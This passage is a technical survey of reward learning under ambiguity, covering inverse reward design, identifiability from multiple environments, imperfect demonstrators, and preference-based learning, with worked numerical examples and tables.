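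This has the same problem as maximin value in the previous section, because rewards have no natural zero. Suppose the robot must choose between two actions, and someone re-encodes the features so that the second action scores 0 on all of them. The robot will then choose the second unless the first is better under every sampled weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the value of the starting state, the average feature totals from training, and a measure of how much reward is available overall. The training averages worked best in their tests, probably because the new maps closely resembled the old ones.

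The experiments used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no information about its value. In a second version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In testing, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The demonstrations couldn't show which sensor mattered, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

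In both versions, the cautious robot ended up on the new cells less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. The cautious robot also avoided lava when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each cell. The task was much harder when the designer based her reward on the output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could easily mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

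The experiments measured how many runs touched lava, but not what the robot gave up by being careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid good things, "like a giant pot of gold". *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights, which counts against a terrain that might be very good as much as one that might be very bad.

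A simple example shows how much regret this can cause. A robot can cross one cell of a new terrain or take a detour with a reward of −0.2. The terrain's reward weight could be anything from −1 to 1, and the demonstrations give no information about it. The table shows the regret of three policies.

| True weight of the new terrain | Always detour (maximin value) | Cross 60% of the time (minimax regret) | Always cross |
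|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lava) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| 0 (harmless) | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 (gold) | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0 |

If most new terrain is harmless, the maximin robot loses 0.2 on nearly every trip for as long as it operates, but it never crosses lava. Few owners would want the minimax-regret robot, which would drive into lava 60% of the time.

That figure assumes lava can be no worse than gold is good. If lava's weight could be as low as −10, the minimax-regret robot would cross only 11% of the time, while the maximin robot would behave as before. The demonstrations provide no evidence about the limits on that weight either, so someone has to choose them.

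### Keeping every reward that fits

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, reach similar behaviour without a prior. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that each weight lies between −1 and 1, and that the expert falls at most ε short of the best possible value. The agent keeps every set of weights w for which

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) − ε for every policy π,

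where μ_E and μ(π) are the average discounted feature totals of the expert and of π. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. The expert's environment supplies the constraints, and the agent plans in its own, which may be different as long as it has the same list of features.

The paper illustrates the rule with two routes and two possible rewards. The top route is worth 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both. The expert takes the top route. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with that choice, because the expert would fall only 20 short of the best route under the second. The maximin agent takes the bottom route, since its worst case is 90 rather than 70. Apprenticeship learning would take the top route, because the bottom route does worse than the expert under the first reward.

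The environment has not changed in this example, so the agent departs from the expert only because it allows for the expert's mistakes. If the first reward is true, the expert was perfect and the agent loses 10 on every trip. If the second is true, the agent gains 20 over the expert. Even a tolerance of 1 would make it switch, because the rewards that fit would then include a mixture of the two under which the top route is worth only 89.

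Huang and colleagues compute such a policy by treating the problem as a repeated game. In each round, the agent picks a policy that does well against the adversary's past weights, and the adversary picks the consistent weights that are worst for the agent's past policies. Both add a little random noise so that neither can exploit the other. The final policy picks one of the agent's past policies at random. The gap between its worst-case value and the best possible shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

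In the grid experiments, the expert acted on a 10 × 10 map with four types of terrain, and the cautious agent had to cross a 50 × 50 map that also had a fifth. The agent avoided the fifth type entirely and otherwise used the terrains in roughly the same proportions as the expert. A comparison agent with the correct weights for the first four types and a random weight for the fifth crossed the fifth type. When moves sometimes went wrong, the cautious agent kept even further away from the unknown terrain. As in the lava experiments, avoiding the new terrain is a success only if that terrain is bad.

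Huang and colleagues suggest that Inverse Reward Design plans "maybe too pessimistically", because it takes the worst case separately for each step or each path. Suppose a robot knows that one of two new terrains, P and Q, has a reward of 1 per cell and the other has a reward of −1, but not which. A detour has a reward of −0.5.

| Plan | Worst case for each step | Worst case for each path | Worst case for the whole policy |
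|---|---|---|---|
| Cross one cell of P and one of Q | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin and cross either P or Q | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Take the detour | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The step-by-step robot always takes the detour because it guards against a world in which P and Q are both bad, even though its information rules that world out. The objection to taking the worst case for each path is weaker, because it applies only to plans that hedge by randomising.

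Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a practical reason for using the step-by-step version, which did much better in their tests. With a limited sample of weights, it only needs each dangerous terrain to be bad in at least one sample, while the path version needs them all to be bad in the same sample. If there is just one new terrain, and its weight is unrelated to the others, all three methods take the detour whenever it reduces reward by less than the worst possible crossing would. Huang and colleagues' method avoids some unnecessary caution, but it is no better at distinguishing lava from gold.

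In the last experiment, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow block to the right. It didn't know what passing either block would do. One expert had worked with only the blue block present and kept to the right. An agent that learned from this expert alone stayed near the centre and avoided both blocks. A second expert had worked with only the yellow block present and had also moved to the right. With both sets of demonstrations, the agent learned that the yellow block was harmless and used much more of the track on that side.

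## Demonstrations from several environments

The second expert helped the pole-balancing agent because that expert had worked in a different environment. A few kinds of extra data can narrow the feasible set much further, sometimes until the remaining ambiguity does not matter.

### Why a second environment helps

The expert in the lever example (with β = 1) pulled the lever 62% of the time when it was equally likely to lead to state 1 or state 2. A learner can work out from this that the lever is worth 0.5 more than the alternative. If x and y are the payoffs in the two states and z is the sure payoff,

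0.5x + 0.5y − z = 0.5.

With z = 0.5, both (x, y) = (1, 1) and (x, y) = (2, 0) satisfy this equation. Suppose the same expert also faces a lever that leads to state 2 with probability 0.75. If the expert again pulls it 62% of the time, then 0.25x + 0.75y − z = 0.5, and subtracting the first equation gives x = y. If the expert pulls it only half the time, the right-hand side is 0 and x exceeds y by 2. In either case, the learner can now predict what the lever would be worth at any odds, up to a constant added to all three payoffs, which doesn't affect any choice between them.

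Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this in general for experts who maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Let λ be the strength of that bonus and V(s) the expert's value of being in state s. Every reward that explains the expert's policy π has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where P gives the transition probabilities. In a single environment, V could be any function at all. With two environments, the learner can write this equation once for each, and both must give the same reward. Setting them equal produces one linear equation for every state and action, and the unknowns are the two value functions. With S states and A actions, there are S·A equations and 2S unknowns. If enough of the equations are independent, they determine both value functions up to a constant, and so the reward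 up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and show that two environments identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2S − 1, meaning that 2S − 1 of the equations are independent. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so a designer can run the test before collecting any demonstrations.

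The test is often easy to pass. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. A 100-cell grid also passed when the two environments differed only in how often a move went astray (20% or 40% of the time). In the same grid, two experts with different discount factors were enough even with identical dynamics, because they weigh the same future rewards differently.

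### How different the environments have to be

If the second lever led to state 2 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.75, the two equations would still be independent, so the reward would still be identifiable. But the learner would have to infer a large difference between x and y from a tiny change in the expert's behaviour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proposed a measure of this in 2024. Each environment has an unidentifiable subspace, which contains every change to the reward that leaves the expert's behaviour the same. For the lever, which has three payoffs, this subspace is a plane. Adding a constant to all the payoffs never changes behaviour, so the planes for any two versions of the lever share a line, and they meet at an angle along it. Larger problems have several such angles, called principal angles. The smallest is always 0 because of the shared constants, so the second smallest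 measures how well the two environments complement each other.

The table shows this angle when the first lever has equal odds. The last column assumes that the learner is estimating the lever's value when it always leads to state 2, and that demonstrations in both environments are equally noisy.

| Chance of state 2 with the second lever | Angle between the planes | Demonstrations needed for a given accuracy (relative) |
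|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 1 |
| 0.75 | 16° | 5 |
| 0.51 | 0.7° | 4,900 |

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two main results of the 2024 paper. If the second angle is large enough, a reward learned from both environments transfers to any other dynamics. If the largest angle is small enough, a reward learned in one of the environments already works well in the other. Demonstrations from a second, similar environment therefore add little information about the reward, but moving a learner between the two environments is less risky.

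The learner also has to know the dynamics. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can make dependent equations look independent, so the rank test can pass when it should fail. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for the test. If the estimated transition matrices are within ε of the true ones, the second-smallest singular value of the test matrix must exceed ε√(2A) times the larger discount factor, where A is the number of actions. With 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is about 2.8ε, and it falls as more logged transitions shrink ε.

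### What no set of environments reveals

Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified, even up to a constant, from any number of experts whenever the state includes a variable whose changes depend only on its own past. For a farmer, the weather is such a variable. The farmer may enjoy rain or hate it, but can't change the weather. Any enjoyment that depends on the weather alone therefore adds the same amount to every plan, so it can't be inferred from the farmer's choices.

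Uncertainty about how much reward rain carries matters only if the agent can affect whether it rains. A learner therefore does not need to identify the reward fully to plan optimally in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that demonstrations from two environments are enough for planning in a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would not narrow the reward further. In a grid world where random wind pushes the agent, the reward stayed unidentified however many experts they added, but after four experts with different wind patterns, the learner could plan optimally for any other pattern.

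They found the same in a standard model of business investment, in which productivity fluctuates on its own. The test matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed for identification, yet demonstrations from two levels of volatility were enough to predict behaviour at a third, much higher level. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the same demonstrations identified the weights exactly.

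### Learning from corrections

In 2017, Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh studied a problem they called Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning. An agent acts for a person in a series of different tasks, and the same unknown reward matters in all of them. Whenever the agent does noticeably worse than the person would have, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. According to Villin and colleagues, the paper shows that the agent can identify the reward if it chooses the tasks, and that there is an upper limit on the number of mistakes it makes even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

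The robot that had to cross unknown terrain or take a detour shows how such a limit can arise. The terrain's weight w lies between −1 and 1, and each task offers a detour with a different reward. Suppose the robot plans with the midpoint of the values of w consistent with the corrections so far. Each time it chooses wrongly, the correction rules out at least half of the remaining range, so it can make at most seven mistakes that each lose more than 0.01 in reward, however many tasks it faces.

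With d unknown weights, the robot can plan with the centre of gravity of the set of weights that still fit the demonstrations. A known result in geometry implies that each mistake then removes at least 37% of the set's volume. So the number of mistakes that lose more than ε in reward grows roughly in proportion to d·log(1/ε), and these mistakes eventually stop.

A maximin robot gets the same corrections but can learn much more slowly. Suppose w is 0 and the detours have rewards of −0.999, −0.998, −0.997 and so on. The robot takes the first detour because crossing might be worth −1. The person corrects it, and it learns only that w is at least −0.999. It then takes the second detour because crossing might still be worth −0.999. It makes 989 mistakes that each lose more than 0.01 in reward, and finer steps between the detours would produce more. The corrections would eventually remove the ambiguity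 for either robot, but the maximin robot loses far more reward before then. It always plans with an extreme value of w, so each correction may rule out only a small part of the range.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Many designers can easily change the environment but have to pay for an expert's time. A robotics laboratory, for example, can alter an object's weight much more easily than it can find another skilled operator. Villin and colleagues therefore ask which environments the expert should demonstrate in. They assume a finite list of available dynamics, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness of known strength.

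For each environment, they calculate how much small changes in the reward weights alter the expert's best behaviour. Some changes have no effect, including potential shaping and changes to the reward in states the expert can't reach. The directions of change that do have an effect form the environment's identifiable subspace. Combining these subspaces across all the environments gives the joint identifiable subspace, U, which contains everything the learner could ever find out about the weights from those environments.

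The algorithm has two phases:

1. During the warm-up, the expert demonstrates in each environment in turn, until the learner has a rough estimate of the reward.
2. In the active phase, the learner uses that estimate to work out which environment would add the most information relative to what it already has. The expert demonstrates there, and the learner updates the estimate and repeats the process.

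Let H be the matrix of information collected so far and H_P the information that one more round in environment P would provide. For a direction v in the space of weights, the ratio (vᵀH_P v)/(vᵀH v) is large if P is informative about v and earlier demonstrations were not. The information gain of P is the largest value of this ratio over directions in U. After the warm-up, the learner's regret in P is at most this gain multiplied by the squared size of its confidence region, so the learned reward might still fail in an environment with a high gain.

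Theorem 3.7 covers environments that aren't on the list. With high probability, the regret in a new environment P is at most of the order of

d*·d_U/(nm) + g⊥(P)·B²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of rounds, m is the number of demonstrations per round, d_U is the dimension of U, and d* is a related measure that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. B is the largest size the weights could have. The quantity g⊥(P) measures how much the best behaviour in P depends on directions outside U, which none of the available environments reveals.

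The first term falls to 0 as demonstrations accumulate. The second term doesn't depend on n or m, so some loss may remain however much data is collected, and only a better list of environments can reduce this term. It is 0 if every direction that matters in P lies in U. The two terms give an upper bound, so the actual loss may be smaller. The number of available environments appears in neither term and affects only the length of the warm-up.

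The algorithm's estimate starts at 0, and each update changes it only in directions the demonstrations can inform. In all other directions it stays at 0, like the anchors in the previous section, so the algorithm isn't pessimistic about what it can't learn. A cautious planner could instead guard against the worst values in those directions, but it would risk the same losses as the robot that avoided gold along with lava.

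### How much the choice matters

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner received a total of 100 demonstrations, each 100 steps long, from 10 training environments. They measured its highest regret over 1,000 new environments. In the "uniformly diverse" sets, every training environment was meant to differ from the others by about the same amount. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some were much more isolated than others. The table gives regret multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

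| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an earlier active method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, nearly all of the improvement comes from using several environments. Taking them in turn cuts regret from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing them actively cuts it only slightly further, to 2.86. How they are chosen matters much more in the arbitrarily diverse sets, where taking them in turn does barely better than copying the expert. As the theorem predicts, the single-environment methods increasingly stopped improving on the training environments as the sets became more diverse.

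The angles alone don't explain these results. The second angle averaged 0.57 radians in the arbitrarily diverse sets but only 0.03 in the uniformly diverse ones, far below the 0.79 the designers aimed for. Yet rewards learned from the uniformly diverse sets transferred better.

The warm-up seems to matter more for the proof than in practice. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the learner did worse with longer warm-ups, although using a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up raised regret by only about 15%.

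A second experiment used 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid, each with the same three goals. Active selection without a warm-up performed as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze, the expert wanders at random, which shows that none of the cells it can reach is worth more than the others. A demonstration can therefore be informative even when the expert cannot reach a goal. However, this inference assumes that the expert moves at random when every goal is blocked. A person might give up and stand still, and the learner could wrongly infer that they valued the cell where they stopped.

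### Imperfect demonstrators

A learner that can't change the environment may still be able to change the demonstrator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study several demonstrators in one environment, none of whom needs to be optimal. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit ε_k on how far they fall short of the best policy. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit.

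A demonstrator known to be nearly optimal can help even when an optimal expert is available. Suppose an expert always takes road a rather than b or c, and then road a closes. The agent can't tell from the expert's choices whether b or c is better. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the lowest worst-case regret it can guarantee is 0.5, by tossing a coin. Now suppose a second driver always took b and is known to have lost at most 0.1 by doing so. Since c can't be better than a, the agent's regret from taking b is at most 0.1. It can lower its worst-case regret to about 0.09 by occasionally taking c at random.

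Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and they give a condition that guarantees it shrinks. Let N be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the share of time the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. If rewards are scaled to sum to 1 over all pairs, the set shrinks whenever the new demonstrator's declared limit is below α/N. For example, if the earlier demonstrators visited 20 pairs and the new one spends 40% of the time on others, a limit below 0.02 is enough.

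Two more results describe how close the learner can get to the rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal. In the first, the remaining error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators must vary enough, and the declared limit on how far each falls short of optimal must be close to the actual shortfall. A loose limit excludes few rewards, while one that is too strict can exclude the true reward, an error that more demonstrations from the same person wouldn't correct.

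These results don't identify the reward up to a constant, because the constant reward always stays in the feasible set.

### When a rival is part of the environment

Economists face a harder version of the problem when the expert is a firm with competitors. Suppose a firm earns 4 by entering a market if its rival stays out, and loses 2 if the rival enters too. If the rival enters half the time, entry earns 1 on average, the same as if the rival didn't matter and entry always earned 1. A researcher can tell these two cases apart only by seeing how the firm responds when the rival's behaviour changes.

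Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show that changes in the dynamics can't make up for too little variation in the rival's behaviour. With M states, B possible combinations of rival actions and no restrictions on the payoffs, identifying the payoffs up to a constant requires at least two sets of dynamics and at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) patterns of rival behaviour, rounded up. For 12 states and one rival that either enters or stays out, the minimum is three patterns.

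Three patterns can satisfy this condition even if they are almost identical. If the rival's chance of entering rises from 50% to 60%, the value of entry in the example falls from 1 to 0.4. If it rises only to 50.1%, the value falls to 0.994, and the researcher has to detect a change one hundredth as large. Liu and Lin prove that when a rival's behaviour varies a tenth as much, estimation needs roughly 100 times as much data. For payoffs that depend on two rivals jointly, it needs about 10,000 times as much, and no choice of dynamics avoids this.

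Liu and Lin checked how much variation real data contain, using American Airlines' decisions to serve routes on which Southwest was a potential rival. The data cover 241 US routes from 2016 to 2019. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters, so American rarely had to decide without it. They grouped the data in five ways, by period and distance, to look for differences in Southwest's behaviour. In three of these groupings, the differences were no larger than sampling noise would produce.

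In the main analysis, some of the payoffs that depend on Southwest were formally identifiable. Even for the best-measured of these, the confidence interval was 52.7 units wide on a log-odds scale, while American's behaviour varied over only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much independent information. More data could in theory remove this uncertainty, but the data are historical, and nobody can rerun those years with Southwest behaving less consistently.

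### Misjudging the expert

The identification results from several environments assume the learner knows how the expert turns rewards into choices. Suppose the lever's true payoffs are (1, 1), but the expert finds the second environment unfamiliar and acts more randomly there, with β = 0.4 instead of 1. The expert then pulls the second lever 55% of the time. A learner that still assumes β = 1 concludes that this lever is only 0.2 better than the sure payoff. From the two equations, it infers that a lever leading only to state 2 would be 0.1 worse than the sure payoff, when it would actually be 0.5 better. It therefore always turns that lever down and loses 0.5 each time. More demonstrations in the same two environments make the learner more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

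Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to experts who are slightly wrong about the reward or whose randomness differs a little from the assumed level. The regret bound then includes a term proportional to the expert's shortfall, and more demonstrations can't reduce that term. Their framework doesn't cover experts who never act randomly. Rolland and colleagues show that their results also hold for other forms of the randomness bonus, but they leave open whether any of these forms describes people well.

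The problems are also small. The theory behind the rank test and the active algorithm assumes finitely many states, and the algorithm also needs the right features in advance. Villin and colleagues suggest that a neural network could learn the features, but haven't tested this.

A third environment can at least expose a mistake about the expert. Suppose its lever has a 25% chance of leading to state 2. From the first two levers, the misled learner would predict that the expert pulls this one about 69% of the time. The expert would actually pull it 62% of the time if back to normal and 55% if not. With enough demonstrations, the learner would find that no reward fits all three environments, although it still wouldn't know which of its assumptions was wrong.

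## Comparisons from one consistent judge

Demonstrations show only what an expert chose. A judge who compares runs can also rank outcomes that nobody would choose and different outcomes of the same action. In the lever example, demonstrations couldn't distinguish the payoffs (1, 1) from (2, 0), but a judge who sees where the lever led can. Runs that end in state 1 and state 2 are equally good under (1, 1), but the run that ends in state 1 is better under (2, 0).

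If a single judge gives all the labels and always applies the same reward, what we can learn from the labels depends mostly on how the judge makes mistakes.

### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described the usual model of a fallible judge in 1952. If two runs have total rewards G₁ and G₂, a Bradley–Terry judge prefers run 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

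where β measures how reliable the judge is. The log-odds of preferring run 1 are therefore β(G₁ − G₂). As with a Boltzmann-rational expert, the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one run is. A noiseless judge always prefers the run with the higher total, which reveals only the order.

Skalse and colleagues work out what remains unknown if the judge compares every possible pair an unlimited number of times and the learner knows β. In the table, "scale" means that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the labels unchanged.

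| Theorem | What the judge compares | Judge | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Any fragments of runs | Bradley–Terry | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| 3.9 | Complete runs | Bradley–Terry | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for transitions no run can reach |
| 3.10 | Any fragments of runs | Noiseless | Scale and rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
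| 3.11 | Complete runs | Noiseless | At least scale and everything in the row for Theorem 3.9 |
| 3.12 | Gambles over complete runs | Noiseless | Scale and everything in the row for Theorem 3.9 |

Theorem 3.8 leaves so little ambiguity about the reward because a fragment can be a single step or even empty. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment reveals that step's reward.

Theorem 3.9 is nearly as useful in practice. Potential shaping does not change which policies are optimal under any dynamics, so a reward learned from a Bradley–Terry judge transfers to every new environment whose transitions could already occur in the old one. Demonstrations from one environment do not guarantee this.

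Skalse and colleagues point out that noiseless comparisons, unlike an optimal expert's demonstrations, may not provide enough information to act well even in the original environment if it involves chance.

### A gamble that a ranking can't settle

Suppose there are three outcomes, with A worth 1, C worth 0 and B worth some unknown amount u in between. The agent must choose between B and a gamble with equal chances of A and C. The gamble is worth 0.5, so B is better if u is above 0.5.

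Suppose A is worth 1, C is worth 0 and B is worth u, and an agent repeatedly chooses between B and an even gamble on A or C. A noiseless judge ranks A above B and B above C for every u between 0 and 1, so a million more of these labels would reveal nothing more about u. A maximin agent takes the gamble because B could be worth almost nothing. If u is 0.9, it loses an average of 0.4 on every choice, forever. A minimax-regret agent picks each option half the time, which limits its worst-case expected regret to 0.25, and it loses 0.2 on average if u is 0.9. With a uniform prior over u, B and the gamble have the same expected value.

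The pessimist's choice also depends on an arbitrary convention. The example fixes A at 1 and C at 0, but we could fit the same ranking by fixing A at 1 and B at 0 and letting C be any negative number. The gamble's worst case would then have no lower limit, and both the maximin and minimax-regret agents would take B. Maximin needs a fixed zero, as noted earlier, but both rules also need a fixed scale, which a ranking doesn't supply.

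Theorem 3.12 suggests a simple remedy, which is to let the judge compare gambles. To settle this choice, the agent only needs to ask whether B is better than the even gamble. If it will face other odds later, it can ask the judge to compare B with a 50% chance of A, then with a 25% or 75% chance depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range for u, so seven answers narrow it to less than 0.01. However, the judge must weigh probabilities consistently, as expected-utility theory requires, and people often don't.

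### What the judge's mistakes add

Now suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of preferring A to B are β(1 − u), and the log-odds of preferring B to C are βu. Their ratio is (1 − u) to u, so the learner can recover u without knowing β.

With β = 1 and u = 0.9, the judge prefers A to B 52.5% of the time and B to C 71.1% of the time. A cautious agent can put a confidence interval around each frequency and plan for the lowest u consistent with both intervals. If the observed frequencies match the true ones and both intervals hold with 95% probability, the agent switches to B after about 254 comparisons of each pair and then has zero regret, even though it still plans for the worst case.

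A more reliable judge isn't always more helpful. With β = 200, the judge would prefer B to A only about once in 500 million comparisons. Unlimited data would still reveal u in theory, but in practice this judge is as uninformative as a noiseless one.

The method also depends on the learner assuming the right pattern of mistakes. Suppose the log-odds actually equal the square root of the gap between two outcomes. With u = 0.9, they are 0.32 for A over B and 0.95 for B over C, and a learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model estimates u as 0.75. This error does no harm with an even gamble, because the learner only needs to know which gap is larger, and any judge who makes fewer mistakes on larger gaps reveals that. But if the gamble has an 80% chance of A, the learner takes it and loses an expected 0.1 each time, however many labels it gets.

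Comparing A with C would expose the error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for A over C must equal the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C, so the learner would predict that the judge prefers A to C 78% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. A judge who got every pair right 75% of the time, however large the gap between the two options, would also fail this test.

If the learner fits the model anyway, its estimate depends on which pairs the judge saw. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the standard method converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the judge's real behaviour in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. In the example, the estimate of u is 0.75 if the judge never compares A with C, and about 0.78 if all three pairs are equally common.

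### Short segments and tasks that can end early

Judges often compare short segments of equal length instead of complete runs, and this can lose information that no amount of data restores. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) study a judge who compares segments only by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. They prove that such comparisons can fail to identify the optimal policy in three situations.

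**The judge makes no mistakes.** One of their proofs uses a choice like the gamble above. The safe action has a reward of 0. The risky action loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins a prize, which could be either 11 or 9. Outcomes rank the same way with either prize, but the risky action is the better choice only if the prize is 11.

Their other proof doesn't involve chance. Suppose an agent can leave a building by a quick exit with a reward of −10 or by a route of two steps with equal rewards. If each step's reward is −4, the route is better, and if it is −6, the exit is better. A judge who compares single steps prefers a step on the route to the quick exit in both cases, so the comparisons don't show which way out is better. Comparing longer segments would solve this problem, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar one for any fixed length.

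Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes the totals of all equal-length segments by the same amount, so the labels stay the same, even from a Bradley–Terry judge. But it can change the best policy if the task can end early. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The agent should then reach the goal as quickly as possible. If we add 2 to every step, each reward becomes +1 and the agent should avoid the goal for as long as possible. Theorem 3.8 avoids this problem only because it allows the judge to compare segments of different lengths.

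A maximin agent assumes that every step earns the lowest possible reward, so it stops as soon as it can. Suppose a run lasts up to 10 steps, the agent can stop after one, and each step earns the same unknown amount between −1 and 1. If that amount is 0.5, the agent earns 0.5 per run instead of the 5 it could have earned. Knox and colleagues found that learners using partial return did catastrophically badly in grid worlds with early endings unless the researchers corrected for the missing constant. Many designers avoid the problem by making every run the same length.

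**When each segment is one step long**, the comparisons provide no information about the discount factor γ, even though the best choice can depend on it. For example, an agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and 1.5 two steps later should wait if γ is 0.9 but not if it is 0.8. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of human preferences, in fine-tuning language models, used one-step segments.

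Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a segment by its regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Such a judge prefers a good decision with an unlucky outcome to a bad decision with a lucky one. They prove that these comparisons identify the set of optimal policies in all three situations, even without noise. When people recruited online compared segments of a delivery task, the regret model also predicted their choices better than partial return did.

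A judge of decisions must already be able to recognise good ones, though, and the reward may not transfer. It would give the same labels for both of the lever's possible sets of payoffs, whereas a judge of outcomes can tell them apart. Which judge is more useful therefore depends on whether the dynamics will change.

### Pessimism whose cost disappears

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) show in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that being pessimistic about rewards need not permanently reduce an agent's performance. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, learns from N pairs of logged runs that a judge has compared. It assumes a known link function, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, and a class of candidate rewards that contains the true one. A candidate can assign a reward to a whole run rather than to separate steps.

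Where Uehara and Sun's method keeps a set of plausible transition models, FREEHAND keeps a set of rewards, namely those that explain the judge's labels almost as well as the best candidate does. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

min over remaining rewards r of J_r(π) − (the average of r over reference runs).

Zhan and colleagues subtract the reference reward because comparisons give information about the difference in reward between two runs, but not about either run's reward alone. Suppose two candidate rewards remain. Under the first, runs X, Y and a reference run Z earn 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Under the second, they earn 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9. Ordinary maximin picks X, because its lowest reward is 0.3 and Y's is 0.1. FREEHAND picks Y, because Y earns 0.1 more than Z under both candidates, whereas X earns 0.1 less than Z under the second.

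The logged runs make a good reference because the agent is then sure to do at least as well as their average, provided the true reward is among the remaining candidates.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret relative to a target policy is at most of the order of

C_r · κ · √(ln(M/δ) / N),

where M measures the size of the class of rewards. C_r is a coverage coefficient. It compares how wrong a candidate could be about the difference between the target policy and the reference with how wrong it is about the logged pairs. If C_r is finite for the optimal policy, regret falls to 0 as 1/√N, the same rate as for pessimism about dynamics.

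The factor κ is large if the judge almost never errs on pairs with the widest gaps in total reward. For a Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1, it is about 5 if total rewards range from 0 to 1 and about 150 if they range from 0 to 5. The number of comparisons the bound requires grows with κ², so it is almost 900 times larger in the second case.

Zhan and colleagues also extend the method to unknown dynamics by taking the worst case over rewards and transition models together. The bound then gains a second term that also shrinks as 1/√N. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) give a bound in which logged transitions reduce one term and comparisons reduce the other, so plenty of one kind of data can't make up for a shortage of the other.

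### Runs that always tie

The coverage condition is stricter than in ordinary offline learning. Suppose a run has two steps, and the agent chooses action a or b at each. The first reward function gives 1 for a and 0 for b, and the second swaps these values. The logs contain only two kinds of run, in equal numbers.

| Run | In the logs? | Total under reward 1 | Total under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
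| a, then b | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| b, then a | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| a, then a | No | 2 | 0 |
| b, then b | No | 0 | 2 |

The logged runs tie under both rewards, so an agent can't distinguish the two rewards even with unlimited comparisons. Any policy's regrets under the two rewards add up to 2, so every agent, however cautious, has a regret of at least 1 under one of them.

The logs cover both actions at both steps, and the usual per-step coverage coefficient is only 2. If the logs had recorded the reward at each step, as in ordinary offline learning, a single run would have settled the question. Zhan and colleagues use this example to prove that per-step coverage isn't enough when a judge compares whole runs. For any per-step coefficient C above 1, there are problems in which regret is at least of order min(C − 1, 1), however large N is.

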